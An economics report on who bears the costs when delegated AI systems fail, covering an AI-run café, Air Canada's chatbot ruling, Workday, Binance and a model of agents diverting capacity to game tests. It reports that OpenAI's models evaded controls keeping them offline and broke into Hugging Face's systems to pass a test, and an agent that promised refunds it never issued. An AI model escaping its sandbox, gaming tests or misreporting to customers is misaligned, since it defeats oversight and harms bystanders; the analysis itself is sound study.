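# The external costs of AI failures: what the firm that delegates does not pay

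## What it means for a cost to fall outside the firm

An external cost is a cost that one party's decision creates and another party bears. Economists' usual example is factory smoke. AI systems that place orders or answer customers create external costs when they make mistakes and the firm that chose to rely on them pays for only some of the damage. The size of the unpaid part matters because the firm also decides how carefully to check the system, and it has little reason to spend money preventing losses that other people will bear.

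For example, a café might let an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) order its milk. On Monday the agent orders a week's supply. It then loses the record of that order and repeats it on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. The café pours some of the surplus away and sends the rest back to the wholesaler, who can no longer sell it. A rival café finds the wholesaler out of stock and turns customers away on Saturday. A barista spends an unpaid evening moving crates.

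The invented case closely resembles a real one. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) describes a café in Stockholm where the startup Andon Labs put an agent running on Google's Gemini model in charge of stock, hiring and most other business. The agent ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café, bought far too much bread on some days and missed the bakeries' deadlines on others, and messaged baristas outside working hours. Andon Labs attributed the ordering trouble to the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of the window, the agent has no trace of it. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of the agent sending suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change a wrong order. According to the lifestyle site Happy Mag, the agent also asked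 staff to put business expenses on their own credit cards for a while. Neither AP nor Willison mentions a loss to a rival, but such a loss would probably go unreported, since a café owner who finds a wholesaler out of stock has no reason to suspect another café's software.

Delegation here means handing a task to an AI system and deciding how closely to check it. The delegating firm makes both choices, so in the milk case it is the café, not the company that built the model. A reliability failure occurs when an AI system does its assigned task wrongly, or not at all, without anyone intending harm. This excludes hacking, fraud, and harm from AI that works as its owner wanted. The private cost of a failure is the loss the café bears. The social cost is the total loss to everyone, including the café, and the externality, or external cost, is the difference between the two.

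The economist Arthur Pigou described externalities in *The Economics of Welfare* as a divergence between "private" and "social net product". Faivre and Cen point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that he did not use the word "externality" himself. In Pigou's account, A does paid work for B and in doing so harms C, who has no way to make A pay. Factory smoke, for example, dirtied clothes and damaged buildings, and the townspeople paid for the washing and the repairs. Because A considers only their own costs and receipts, A does more of the harmful work than would be best for everyone together.

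One of Pigou's lesser-known examples is more useful for understanding AI failures. A landowner who preserves game lets rabbits overrun the property next door, and the neighbour bears the cost, unless the two are landlord and tenant, in which case an adjustment to the rent compensates for it. The rabbits do the same damage either way, but only a landlord and tenant have a contract that can account for the loss.

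This report divides the people harmed into two groups. A customer is anyone harmed who has a contract or a direct dealing with the delegating firm, a broad use of the word that includes the wholesaler and the barista. A bystander, such as the rival café, had no dealing with the firm and no say in the delegation. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a pedestrian who never bought the car but is at risk when its brakes fail. Some cases are harder to classify. Willison complains that the Stockholm agent wasted the time of the police, who had to send back a permit application because the agent had made up its sketch of the street. The police count as customers because they dealt directly with the café, but they had no contract and no way to charge for their time.

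Some definitions of an externality are narrower. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a cost to an uninvolved party, which would exclude the wholesaler. The wider definition works better for predicting how careful a firm will be, because the café doesn't count the part of the wholesaler's loss that it never pays, just as it doesn't count the rival's loss.

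### The accounting identity

The external cost that a firm should expect to create in a year is:

**Expected external cost = p[(1 − r_c)c + (1 − r_b)b] + the joint-failure loss that others bear**

| Symbol | Meaning | Milk case |
|---|---|---|
| p | the chance that the failure happens in a given year | 0.4 |
| a | the firm's own loss, before it pays anything to anyone harmed | $1,000 |
| c | customers' losses | $2,000 |
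| r_c | the recovery share for customers | 0.5 |
| b | bystanders' losses | $500 |
| r_b | the recovery share for bystanders | 0 |

A recovery share is the fraction of an outsider's loss that returns to the firm through refunds, damages, fines or lost business. The formula omits the firm's own loss, a, because the firm pays all of it. That loss is part of the private cost, which is p(a + r_c c + r_b b) plus any part of the joint-failure loss that the firm bears. Private cost and external cost add up to social cost.

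The café's figures are invented to illustrate the calculation. Only one café fails, so the joint-failure term is zero. Half of the customers' $2,000 plus all of the rival's $500 is $1,500, and a 40% chance of that is an external cost of $600 a year. The private cost is 40% of $2,000, or $800, so the social cost is $1,400. Now suppose a manager could prevent the failure entirely by reading every order before it goes out, which would take $900 worth of time a year. Counting only the losses that reach it, the café correctly concludes that it would spend $900 to save $800, so it doesn't have the orders checked. The check would have saved $1,400 for the café, its customers and its rival combined.

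The joint-failure loss is the loss from several firms failing at once, beyond the sum of their separate losses. If every café in town quadruples its milk order in the same week, the wholesaler may have nothing left for the hospital. This loss depends on the chance that failures coincide, which p does not measure, so it is outside the brackets as a separate expected yearly amount.

The recovery share measures what the firm pays, which can differ from what the person harmed receives. If the city fines the café $300 over the rival's lost Saturday, r_b rises from 0 to 0.6 and the café has a new reason to check its orders, but the rival is no better off. The identity is therefore useful for working out how a firm will behave, but not for judging whether the people harmed got a fair deal.

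### When the parties can bargain it away

Pigou held that no change to the contract between A and B could repair a harm to C, and looked to the state for taxes and bounties. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that A and C might strike a deal of their own. In his example, a neighbour's cattle stray onto a farmer's field, and adding a third steer to the herd raises the crop damage from $3 to $6 a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, the third steer is worth keeping only if it brings in more than $3 beyond its other costs. If the law does not, the farmer will offer up to $3 a year to have the steer gone, and a cattle-raiser who keeps it gives up that money. Provided that bargaining itself costs nothing, the third steer costs its owner $3 a year under either rule, so the herd ends up the same size and the law affects only how wealth is divided between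 the two.

Coase also insisted that the harm is reciprocal, since sparing the farmer hurts the cattle-raiser, and that the person harmed may therefore be the one who can avoid it most cheaply. Suppose a field yields $12 of crops and costs $10 to work, so the farmer clears $2, while the cattle-raiser owes $3 a year for damage there. Any payment between $2 and $3 for leaving the field unplanted makes both of them better off. In the milk case, the wholesaler's order desk might hold any order that repeats yesterday's until someone confirms it by phone. If that costs $150 a year, it is cheaper than the manager's $900, and two firms that already trade with each other can write it into their terms whichever of them the law would hold liable.

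So the wholesaler's loss is probably fixable, but the rival's is much harder to fix. Coase wrote that to make a deal, someone has to find out whom to deal with, make contact, negotiate, draw up a contract and then check that the other side keeps to it. The rival can't take the first step, because it doesn't know that an AI agent emptied the wholesaler's shelves. The café couldn't have made an offer in advance either, because nobody could say which of its neighbours would run short. Coase conceded that private bargaining over smoke can fail because smoke affects so many people. Bargaining over an AI failure can fail even when there are few victims, if nobody can trace the cause. Faivre and Cen cite discrimination, among other examples, because a person turned down for a job or a loan can seldom link the harm to a specific system.

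AI agents might make bargaining cheaper. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) discusses economists' speculation about a "Coasean Singularity", in which agents lower transaction costs so much that custom agreements become routine. This would help the café and the wholesaler. It would do little for a rival with nobody to negotiate with, although cheap automated records might conceivably help to trace some causes. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) raises a harder objection. It models firms that replace workers with AI and reduce one another's sales by doing so. In that model free negotiation is not enough, because automating remains each firm's best move whatever the others do, and an agreement among all of them does not hold. Layoffs are not reliability failures, but the same problem could arise wherever many firms would have to restrain themselves together.

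Coase argued that government action has costs too, sometimes large ones, and that doing nothing will often cost less. An external cost therefore does not by itself justify regulation.

### Real losses and transfers

The rival's $500 loss overstates the loss to society. Most of the people who couldn't get a coffee there on Saturday got one somewhere else. If other cafés earned an extra $400 that day, then $400 of the rival's loss was what economists call a transfer, money that went to one business instead of another. Only the remaining $100 is value that nobody has any more. Using $100 instead of $500 for b lowers the external cost from $600 to $440 a year and the social cost from $1,400 to $1,240. The $900 check is still worth having, but a $1,300 check is not, although it would have seemed worthwhile under the uncorrected figures.

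Pigou argued that when new machinery lowers prices, the old producers lose revenue, but buyers save as much as the producers lose. He therefore rejected the argument that railways should have to compensate canals. Similarly, Faivre and Cen hold that replacing labour with AI is not itself an externality, though its wider effects, such as a fall in payroll tax revenue, may be.

A transfer between two outsiders adds nothing to the external cost, but a transfer from an outsider to the delegating firm does, even though it adds nothing to the social cost. AP reports that in an earlier vending machine simulation by Andon Labs, the agent promised customers refunds and never issued them. The business gained exactly what the customers lost, which gives an owner less reason to fix the fault than if the money had vanished.

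It is easy to count a loss twice. The $1,000 that the café pays the wholesaler towards the ruined milk is already in the private cost as r_c c, so we would double-count it if we also added it to a. If the wholesaler recoups the rest by charging other shops more, the total should include either the wholesaler's original loss or the shops' higher bills, but not both. Faivre and Cen raise the same problem for taxes on AI's environmental damage, which they think should cover only the harm that existing taxes miss.

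### Social dilemma or harmony game

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player's result depends on what the others do. A social dilemma is a game in which all players end up worse off when each makes its own best choice than when all show restraint. Cafés are in a social dilemma if each skips the check to save money, and each then loses more from the others' failures than it saved.

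In a harmony game, each player's best choice is also best for the group. Cafés are in a harmony game if each checks its orders because its own spoiled milk would cost more than checking, and this also benefits the other cafés.

Where the external cost falls and how large it is help determine whether firms are in a social dilemma or a harmony game. Askell and colleagues, writing about AI developers that cut safety work to win a race, point out that harm to the public becomes a collective action problem for producers only if the outcome is also bad for the producers. Suppose the rival café uses the same kind of agent. Skipping the $900 check saves each café $100 a year and imposes an expected cost of $200 a year on the other (40% of $500). The $400 that went to other cafés does not benefit these two. Both would do better if both checked, so they are in a social dilemma. If each failure cost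 the other café only $200, the expected harm would be $80, less than the $100 saved. Both cafés would then be better off skipping the check, which is a harmony game, but each café's failures would still cost its wholesaler and barista $400 a year. An agreement between the cafés would not help the wholesaler or barista, because neither café would want to change anything.

Anyone assessing a real delegation can start with the losses of the firm and its customers, where invoices and contracts exist, and estimate how much of the customers' loss comes back to the firm. The next step is to look for bystanders' losses, which are harder to find because they seldom appear in the firm's records. The assessor can then check whether other firms' systems fail at the same times and estimate what those joint failures cost. Cascades, in which one system's action changes conditions so that other systems act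 and enlarge the disturbance, need separate study because a single firm's error can set one off. The assessor can use these amounts to judge whether the firms are in a social dilemma or a harmony game. The choice of remedy depends on that judgement and on whose losses are still uncompensated.

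## Losses the firm pays itself, and losses of its customers

A firm can take good care without paying for all the damage its AI system does, as long as it pays for enough of it. The café in the milk case, which expects to bear $800 of a $1,400 yearly loss, will buy any check that costs less than $800. It decides wrongly only about checks that cost between $800 and $1,400. If most useful checks are cheap, the unpaid $600 has very little effect on what the café does.

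The firm probably bears a large share of the losses itself. An agent that buys the wrong things wastes the firm's money before anyone else's. Customers who get bad answers ask for refunds, and some don't come back. These losses show up in the firm's accounts, which gives managers a reason to look for the cause.

The historical case that best fits this argument is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Its software was conventional, not AI, but the firm had delegated its trading to it without checking it closely enough. A technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that routed customers' orders. The eighth still held a discarded function, and the new code reused a flag that had once switched that function on. When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones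 had gone through, and 212 customer orders turned into more than four million trades. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before trading began, but nobody acted on them.

Knight needed $400 million from outside investors within a week, which heavily diluted its existing shareholders, and its rival Getco took it over the following year. The Commission fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of the $460 million it had already lost. Knight was buying at high prices and selling at low ones, so much of that loss was a transfer to whoever traded against it. Outsiders as a group may even have gained, although the Commission noted that some other investors got worse prices because of the swings. Knight's private cost may well have exceeded the social cost.

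So Knight had a strong reason to check the eight servers but didn't, even though having a second person compare them would have cost almost nothing. Bearing the loss gives a firm a motive to prevent it, but managers also have to realise that the failure is possible, which is hard when it has never happened before.

### A model of market discipline

Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether lost income can restrain AI agents across a whole economy. In the model of Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, each firm has a fixed amount of AI capacity. Its agent splits that capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as getting code to pass a test without making it do what the owner wanted. The owner then hires workers to go with the useful part. Pinter gives the agent an objective with two terms:

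**Agent's payoff = m × profit + ψ log(1 + d/d₀)**

Profit depends on how much useful capacity remains, and m is the fraction of profit the owner can expect to keep after allowing for an economy-wide loss. The second term is the "proxy score", the credit the agent gets from the unauthorised task. It rises with the diverted capacity d, but each further unit adds less. The weight ψ sets how much the score counts relative to profit, and d₀ sets how quickly these additions shrink. The owner knows this objective and gets nothing from the score, but cannot enforce how the agent uses the capacity.

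The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would cost as much in expected profit as it would add to the score:

**m × (profit from one more useful unit) = ψ / (d₀ + d)**

If the left side is larger even when d is zero, the agent diverts nothing. An agent with a bad objective can therefore still behave well, because it gains more from useful work than from diversion.

Prices affect diversion through wages. When agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI for people to work with, so they want fewer workers. The model holds the number of workers fixed, so wages fall until everyone has a job again. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which raises the left side of the equation and discourages further diversion. With the values in Pinter's main illustration, halving useful capacity raises the profit from one more unit by about 74%. Scarcity alone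 would raise it by 59%, and the fall in wages accounts for the rest.

Workers bear part of the losses that discipline the firm. In that illustration, wages are 40% of output, so workers bear 40% of any fall in output. Workers deal directly with the firm, so they count as customers in the broad sense used here, but the model includes no way to compensate them.

The discipline weakens when diversion puts everyone's income at risk. Pinter assumes that more total diversion makes a common loss more likely, for example because a disruption at one firm spreads through systems that others share. The loss reduces profits but does not change the proxy score, since an agent can get credit for passing a test today even if the firm's revenue later falls. As the loss becomes more likely, m falls and useful work counts for less, so agents divert more, which makes the loss more likely still. In one severe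 example, where a common loss destroys 99% of output, the economy can settle with agents diverting either about 3% or about 87% of capacity. Agents have the same objective in both outcomes, and only the amount of diversion they expect from one another differs.

No single owner has a reason to prevent this. When deciding how much AI capacity to install, each owner treats the chance of a common loss as fixed, ignoring how its own agents affect it. In Pinter's one-sector example, firms install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best for people. Adding a second industry can reverse the result, because if device makers install more AI, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which can draw software agents back to useful work.

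Pinter asked four language models for plausible parameter values, three times each. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss over a year. The feedback from common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. This is weak evidence, because the parameter values were guesses about hypothetical software firms and the low diversion was mostly an input to the calculation. Two of the 36 scenarios that the models also supplied imply common-loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

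Price discipline has a more basic limit with reliability failures, because it works on an agent that weighs profit against something else. Pinter does not count honest failures, such as a debugging attempt that doesn't work, as diversion. When the café's agent lost track of its orders, a change in wages would not have prevented it, because only checking helps with that kind of failure.

### How much checking firms buy

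In an extension of the model, Pinter lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for the agent to get credit for bad work. In the one-sector version without a common risk, owners buy slightly too much. Each owner calculates the benefit at the current wage, but when every firm verifies more, useful production expands and wages rise, which offsets part of the benefit. With a common risk, verification also protects other firms. Extra verification may or may not be worth its cost to society in that case, but shifting a little spending from AI capacity to verification raises welfare.

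Legal liability and reputation also affect how much a firm checks AI output. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model a professional, such as a doctor, who can pay to verify an AI recommendation before acting on it. If the doctor is liable for harm to the patient, the doctor has the right incentive to verify. If the AI's developer is liable instead, the doctor has less reason to verify, though they still have a reputation to protect. The doctor may even avoid a useful AI system, knowing that they wouldn't check its recommendations properly and that a bad outcome would damage their reputation.

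De Chiara and colleagues also find that better technology can backfire by leading a firm to drop supervision that is still worth having. The café's figures show one simple way this can happen. Suppose that a check costs $700 a year and prevents the failure entirely. At a 40% chance of failure, the café expects to lose $800, so it buys the check. If a better model reduces the chance to 30%, the café expects to lose only $600 and drops the check. The total cost to society then rises from $700, the price of the check, to $1,050, the expected loss to the café and everyone else.

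Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, is more pessimistic about checking, though the paper is about individual users, not firms. Hila describes five ways of using AI, from working through every argument oneself to accepting answers by default. People who accept by default get more done, and once most people do so, careful users fall behind and feel pressure to join them. Errors then spread while people become less able to spot them. Hila calls this "sociotechnical lock-in" and models it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by delegating, no matter what the others do. The argument is plausible for firms that compete on speed, but Hila assumes the payoffs that produce the dilemma and offers no data on how much anyone checks. Hila also describes outcomes in which a minority keeps verifying or institutions impose rules that reward verification.

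### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Customers who lose money can also take legal action. The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears claims of up to $5,000, according to Lerners LLP's *it was my chatbot not me*.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets between Vancouver and Toronto at full price, applied for the refund on 17 November, and spent much of the winter emailing the airline. In February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed to the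 link. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was a consumer buying its service, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. People who have no such relationship with a firm have a harder time in court, as the next section explains. Air Canada could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. It also relied on its tariff, the terms on which it carries passengers, but never supplied a copy, so the tribunal found that defence unproven, though a firm that files its contract might do better.

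The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest of $36.14 and fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02, in Canadian dollars. The two fares listed in the decision add up to $10 more than the total the tribunal used, so the damages appear to be $10 short. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all, but the tribunal's reasoning does not depend on that.

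The ruling did little to make careless advice expensive. The airline had charged about $650 more than it would have under its chatbot's advice, and the award returned that amount plus $161.14. The tribunal also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare, so the mistake probably brought Air Canada two sales. In such a case, the firm's own loss, a in the accounting identity, may be negative, and the airline gains from every misled customer who doesn't pursue a refund.

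### Why customers recover less than they lose

Moffatt was unusually persistent. They kept the screenshot, complained for months and brought the case without a lawyer. The decision came fifteen months after the first request. Most losses never reach a decision.

Many customers never notice the error. Moffatt found out only because the airline refused the refund. If the chatbot had made the opposite mistake and told a traveller that no bereavement fare existed, the traveller would have paid full price and seen no reason to complain. Complaint records are therefore least informative about errors that deny people something they didn't know they could have.

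Other customers notice the loss but have too little at stake to pursue it. Suppose a coffee roaster's agent overcharges 5,000 online orders by $4 each. Few people will spend an hour on the phone to get $4 back, and if nobody does, the roaster keeps $20,000. A restaurant owner who was overcharged the whole $20,000 would have a lawyer write to the roaster within days.

A contract can also limit what the customer may claim. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever was more. If a bookkeeping firm used the same cap, and its agent filed a new client's taxes late, the client might recover $100 of a $3,000 penalty. Courts don't enforce every such clause, but a customer who believes the clause is valid may never challenge it.

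Arbitration clauses send disputes to a private arbitrator, and in the United States they often bar customers from bringing a claim as a group. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion*, a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on phones that AT&T had advertised as free. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that AT&T could enforce a clause requiring individual arbitration. Under the clause, AT&T would pay the costs of arbitration and at least $7,500 to any customer who won more than its last offer. But individual arbitration compensates only the customers who file, whereas a group claim can recover $30 for everyone affected. OpenAI's 2025 terms for US consumers also contained an arbitration clause and a bar on group claims.

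Finally, a bad reputation does little harm to a firm whose customers have nowhere else to go. If the only broadband provider in a valley installs a support agent that gives useless advice, its customers will complain but keep paying. Customers also have less reason to switch when every rival uses the same model and makes the same mistakes.

### Who paid for the Binance theft

Customers sometimes recover nearly everything. On 29 October 2026 thieves attacked Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance said that fake job interviews and one of its own internal AI tools had played a part (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*). A deliberate theft is not a reliability failure, but the case shows where a loss can end up when a company's own AI tool is involved.

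In its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, Binance estimated the total impact at about $6.3 billion and promised to cover all losses from company money and from SAFU, an emergency reserve for users. Altus (2026) reported in *Binance co-CEO says customers won't lose a dime after massive $6B heist* that by 3 November the co-chief executive, Richard Teng, had said the exchange was absorbing 100% of the losses, and that it had replenished 98% of the assets. A month later, Brooks (2026) reported in *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* that Binance had reimbursed its users.

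The reserve paid for only a small part of this. Stone (2026), in *Binance SAFU Fund Is Half Spent After the Hack*, cites data showing that 7,499 bitcoin left the fund on 31 October. They were worth roughly $580 million, less than a tenth of $6.3 billion. Most of the money came from the company itself, which had set aside about $6.34 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Binance seeks to shore up confidence after record US$6.3 billion heist* (2026). The final loss should be smaller because the $6.3 billion includes roughly $3 billion in frozen assets, as EconoTimes' *Binance Puts Breach Impact at $6.3 Billion, Including Frozen Assets* (2026) explains. If Binance recovers all of those assets, it will have lost about $3.3 billion.

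According to these reports, Binance and its owners bore nearly all of the direct loss. Customers suffered some harms that restoring their balances doesn't repair. Huamani (2026) reported in *Binance flags 'potential security issue,' says approximately $6.3 billion impacted* that Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals after the theft and that the price of bitcoin fell 3.2% that evening. Anyone who wanted to move their coins and sell them elsewhere had to wait. Customers also have less protection against another theft. In early December the reserve held about $500 million, half of the $1 billion that Binance had promised to restore, and when Stone wrote in November the company had given no date for refilling it.

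Binance had strong commercial reasons to pay. A missing balance is obvious and easy to prove, and customers who no longer trust an exchange can take their money to another one. Binance also had enough money to pay, whereas a firm without it could have made the same promise and gone bankrupt.

### Estimating a recovery share

The formula for the customer recovery share is:

**r_c = (refunds + damages + fines + profit lost when customers leave) ÷ customers' losses**

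Customers' losses are harder to measure than the firm's own, because customers who never notice an error don't complain about it. An assessor can get a better estimate than the complaints file gives by taking a random sample of the agent's conversations or orders, looking for errors, working out what each one cost the customer, and scaling up. The firm's accounts should show what it paid in refunds, damages and fines. To estimate lost business, the assessor can compare how often affected customers return with how often similar unaffected customers do. Only the lost profit counts, since the firm no longer pays to serve customers who leave. The section on remedies deals separately with any part of the firm's losses that an insurer pays.

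Suppose an airline's chatbot gives 100 travellers the advice Moffatt got, and each loses $650. The $650 loss and the $200 offer roughly follow Moffatt's case, and the other numbers are invented.

| What happens | Travellers | Cost to the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Never notice | 60 | $0 |
| Notice but let it go | 25 | $0 |
| Complain, then give up | 4 | $0 |
| Accept $200 in cash | 10 | $2,000 |
| Win $650 at a tribunal, ignoring interest and fees | 1 | $650 |
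| Profit lost because 30 of the 40 who noticed fly with a rival | – | $1,200 |
| **Total** | **100** | **$3,850** |

The travellers lost $65,000, so they recover about 6% of their losses. The least certain figure is the number who notice. If 20 or 60 travellers noticed instead of 40, and they behaved in the same proportions, the share recovered would be about 3% or 9%.

To set r_c, an assessor needs to look at payments as well as the contract. The usual mistake is to treat a legal right to compensation as compensation paid. All 100 travellers in the example could have made Moffatt's argument, so an assessor who had read the ruling might set r_c at 1 and conclude that these errors have no external cost, when the external cost is $61,150. Setting r_c at zero because a contract excludes liability is also a mistake, since firms often give refunds they do not owe in order to keep customers.

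## Losses of bystanders

A firm that gives refunds to keep its customers has no such reason to pay a bystander. The rival café that ran out of milk was never a customer of the first café, so it can't threaten to leave, and it had no chance to ask for a guarantee before the agent placed its orders. It may not know that an AI agent was involved. Apart from fines, bad publicity and the occasional voluntary payment, the bystander recovery share, r_b, therefore depends on whether the bystander can win in court.

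### A rejected job applicant

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used hiring software from Workday and got none of them. According to the complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday for discrimination in 2023.

Job applicants are a borderline case between customers and bystanders. They deal with the employer, so they count as its customers in the broad sense used here, but they have no contract with it and can't ask for a different screening tool. Workday sells its software to employers, and applicants are third parties to that sale.

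Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court found it plausible that employers had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. Without that theory, applicants would have to sue the employers one by one. In June 2026 Lin also held that Workday could be liable under California law for screening people in other states and countries, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

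No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated, and Workday denies it. On 10 November 2026 the company asked Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a class and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It adds that applicants describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will report rejections wherever they applied. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

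Mobley suspected that software was involved, but many applicants don't know when an employer uses AI tools in hiring. That may be why few have sued over them, even though, as Claims Journal reports, surveys have found that more than 80% of US employers use them.

### A person defamed by a chatbot

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it replied that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The journalist soon worked out that the accusation was false and never published it.

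Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in May 2025. The Georgia court held that a reader in the journalist's position, who had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors, could not reasonably have taken the reply as fact. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless. Walters conceded that he had lost nothing, so the external cost was close to zero, and the result does not seem unfair.

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that Google's AI search summaries falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. Wolf River could connect the lost contracts to Google because customers mentioned what they had read. It could not trace the loss if a homeowner read the same summary and hired another installer without saying why.

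### A company that another firm's agents broke into

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for a way to pass the test. No person told them to, so this was a reliability failure as this report uses the term, although a person who did the same would probably have committed a crime. OpenAI was both the developer and the delegating firm. Hugging Face had worked with OpenAI before but had no part in these tests.

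For five days Hugging Face thought criminals were attacking it. According to Cameron's *The five-day gap*, it rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside investigators and went to the police. Commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attacker's code because they couldn't tell a victim from an attacker, so the company ran an open Chinese model on its own servers to review more than 17,000 actions, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July.

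OpenAI also suffered large losses. It used 3 million hours of processor time to investigate. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) values that time at $4 million to $15 million, though some of that may have come out of the existing research budget. OpenAI also paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold. In the accounting identity, all of this is the firm's own loss, a. It gives OpenAI a strong reason to prevent another break-in, but none of it pays for the clean-up at Hugging Face.

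Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help its community build cyber defences. OpenAI had not agreed by late July, and its August account describes no payment to Hugging Face. In *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, Novak (2026) reports that Delangue, asked about legal action, told CNN that the company didn't want to sue and, with about 200 people, didn't really have the legal resources. Few bystanders are better placed to seek compensation than Hugging Face, which knew exactly what had happened and who was responsible.

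The Australian government did somewhat better. OpenAI's models entered some of its websites in June, and officials learned of it almost three months later, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). OpenAI then apologised and promised money for cyber defences, according to *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026). A government can pass laws that OpenAI would have to follow, which probably made the company more willing to pay voluntarily.

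Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit in New York, sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face incident, but Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. The suit asks a California court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from accessing computer systems without permission, and it seeks no damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). A win would give OpenAI another reason to be careful, but it would not reimburse Hugging Face for its costs.

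### What a bystander has to prove

Tort law, the part of the law that deals with harm between people who may have no contract, offers a bystander three main routes.

| | Negligence | Strict liability for dangerous activities | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **About the defendant** | Owed the claimant a duty and took less than reasonable care | Carried on an abnormally dangerous activity | Made or sold a defective product |
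| **About the cause** | The carelessness caused the loss | The activity caused the loss | The defect caused the loss |
| **Losses usually covered** | Injury and property damage, and money alone only in special cases | Injury and property damage | Injury and property damage |

If the rival café found out about the milk orders and sued in negligence, it would have to show that a reasonable owner would have foreseen this kind of harm. The first café whose agent forgot its own orders might plausibly say that nobody expected it, but that defence won't be plausible after newspapers have written about such agents. A claimant generally doesn't have to show that the exact way the harm came about was foreseeable, so novel behaviour by an AI system is a weaker excuse than it might seem. OpenAI would have particular trouble using this excuse, because it acknowledges that an internal team noticed agents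 leaving one another messages and reaching the internet in late May, more than a month before the break-in.

The rival would also have to show what reasonable care means when a business uses an AI agent. There is much less agreement about how many of an agent's orders a café should read than about whether a driver should stop at a red light.

Strict liability avoids the argument over whether the defendant was careful, because the defendant pays either way. American courts apply it to activities, such as blasting, that are uncommon and remain very dangerous even when everyone takes care. Using an AI agent to order milk isn't dangerous enough to qualify. Other uses may become too common to qualify as more businesses adopt AI agents.

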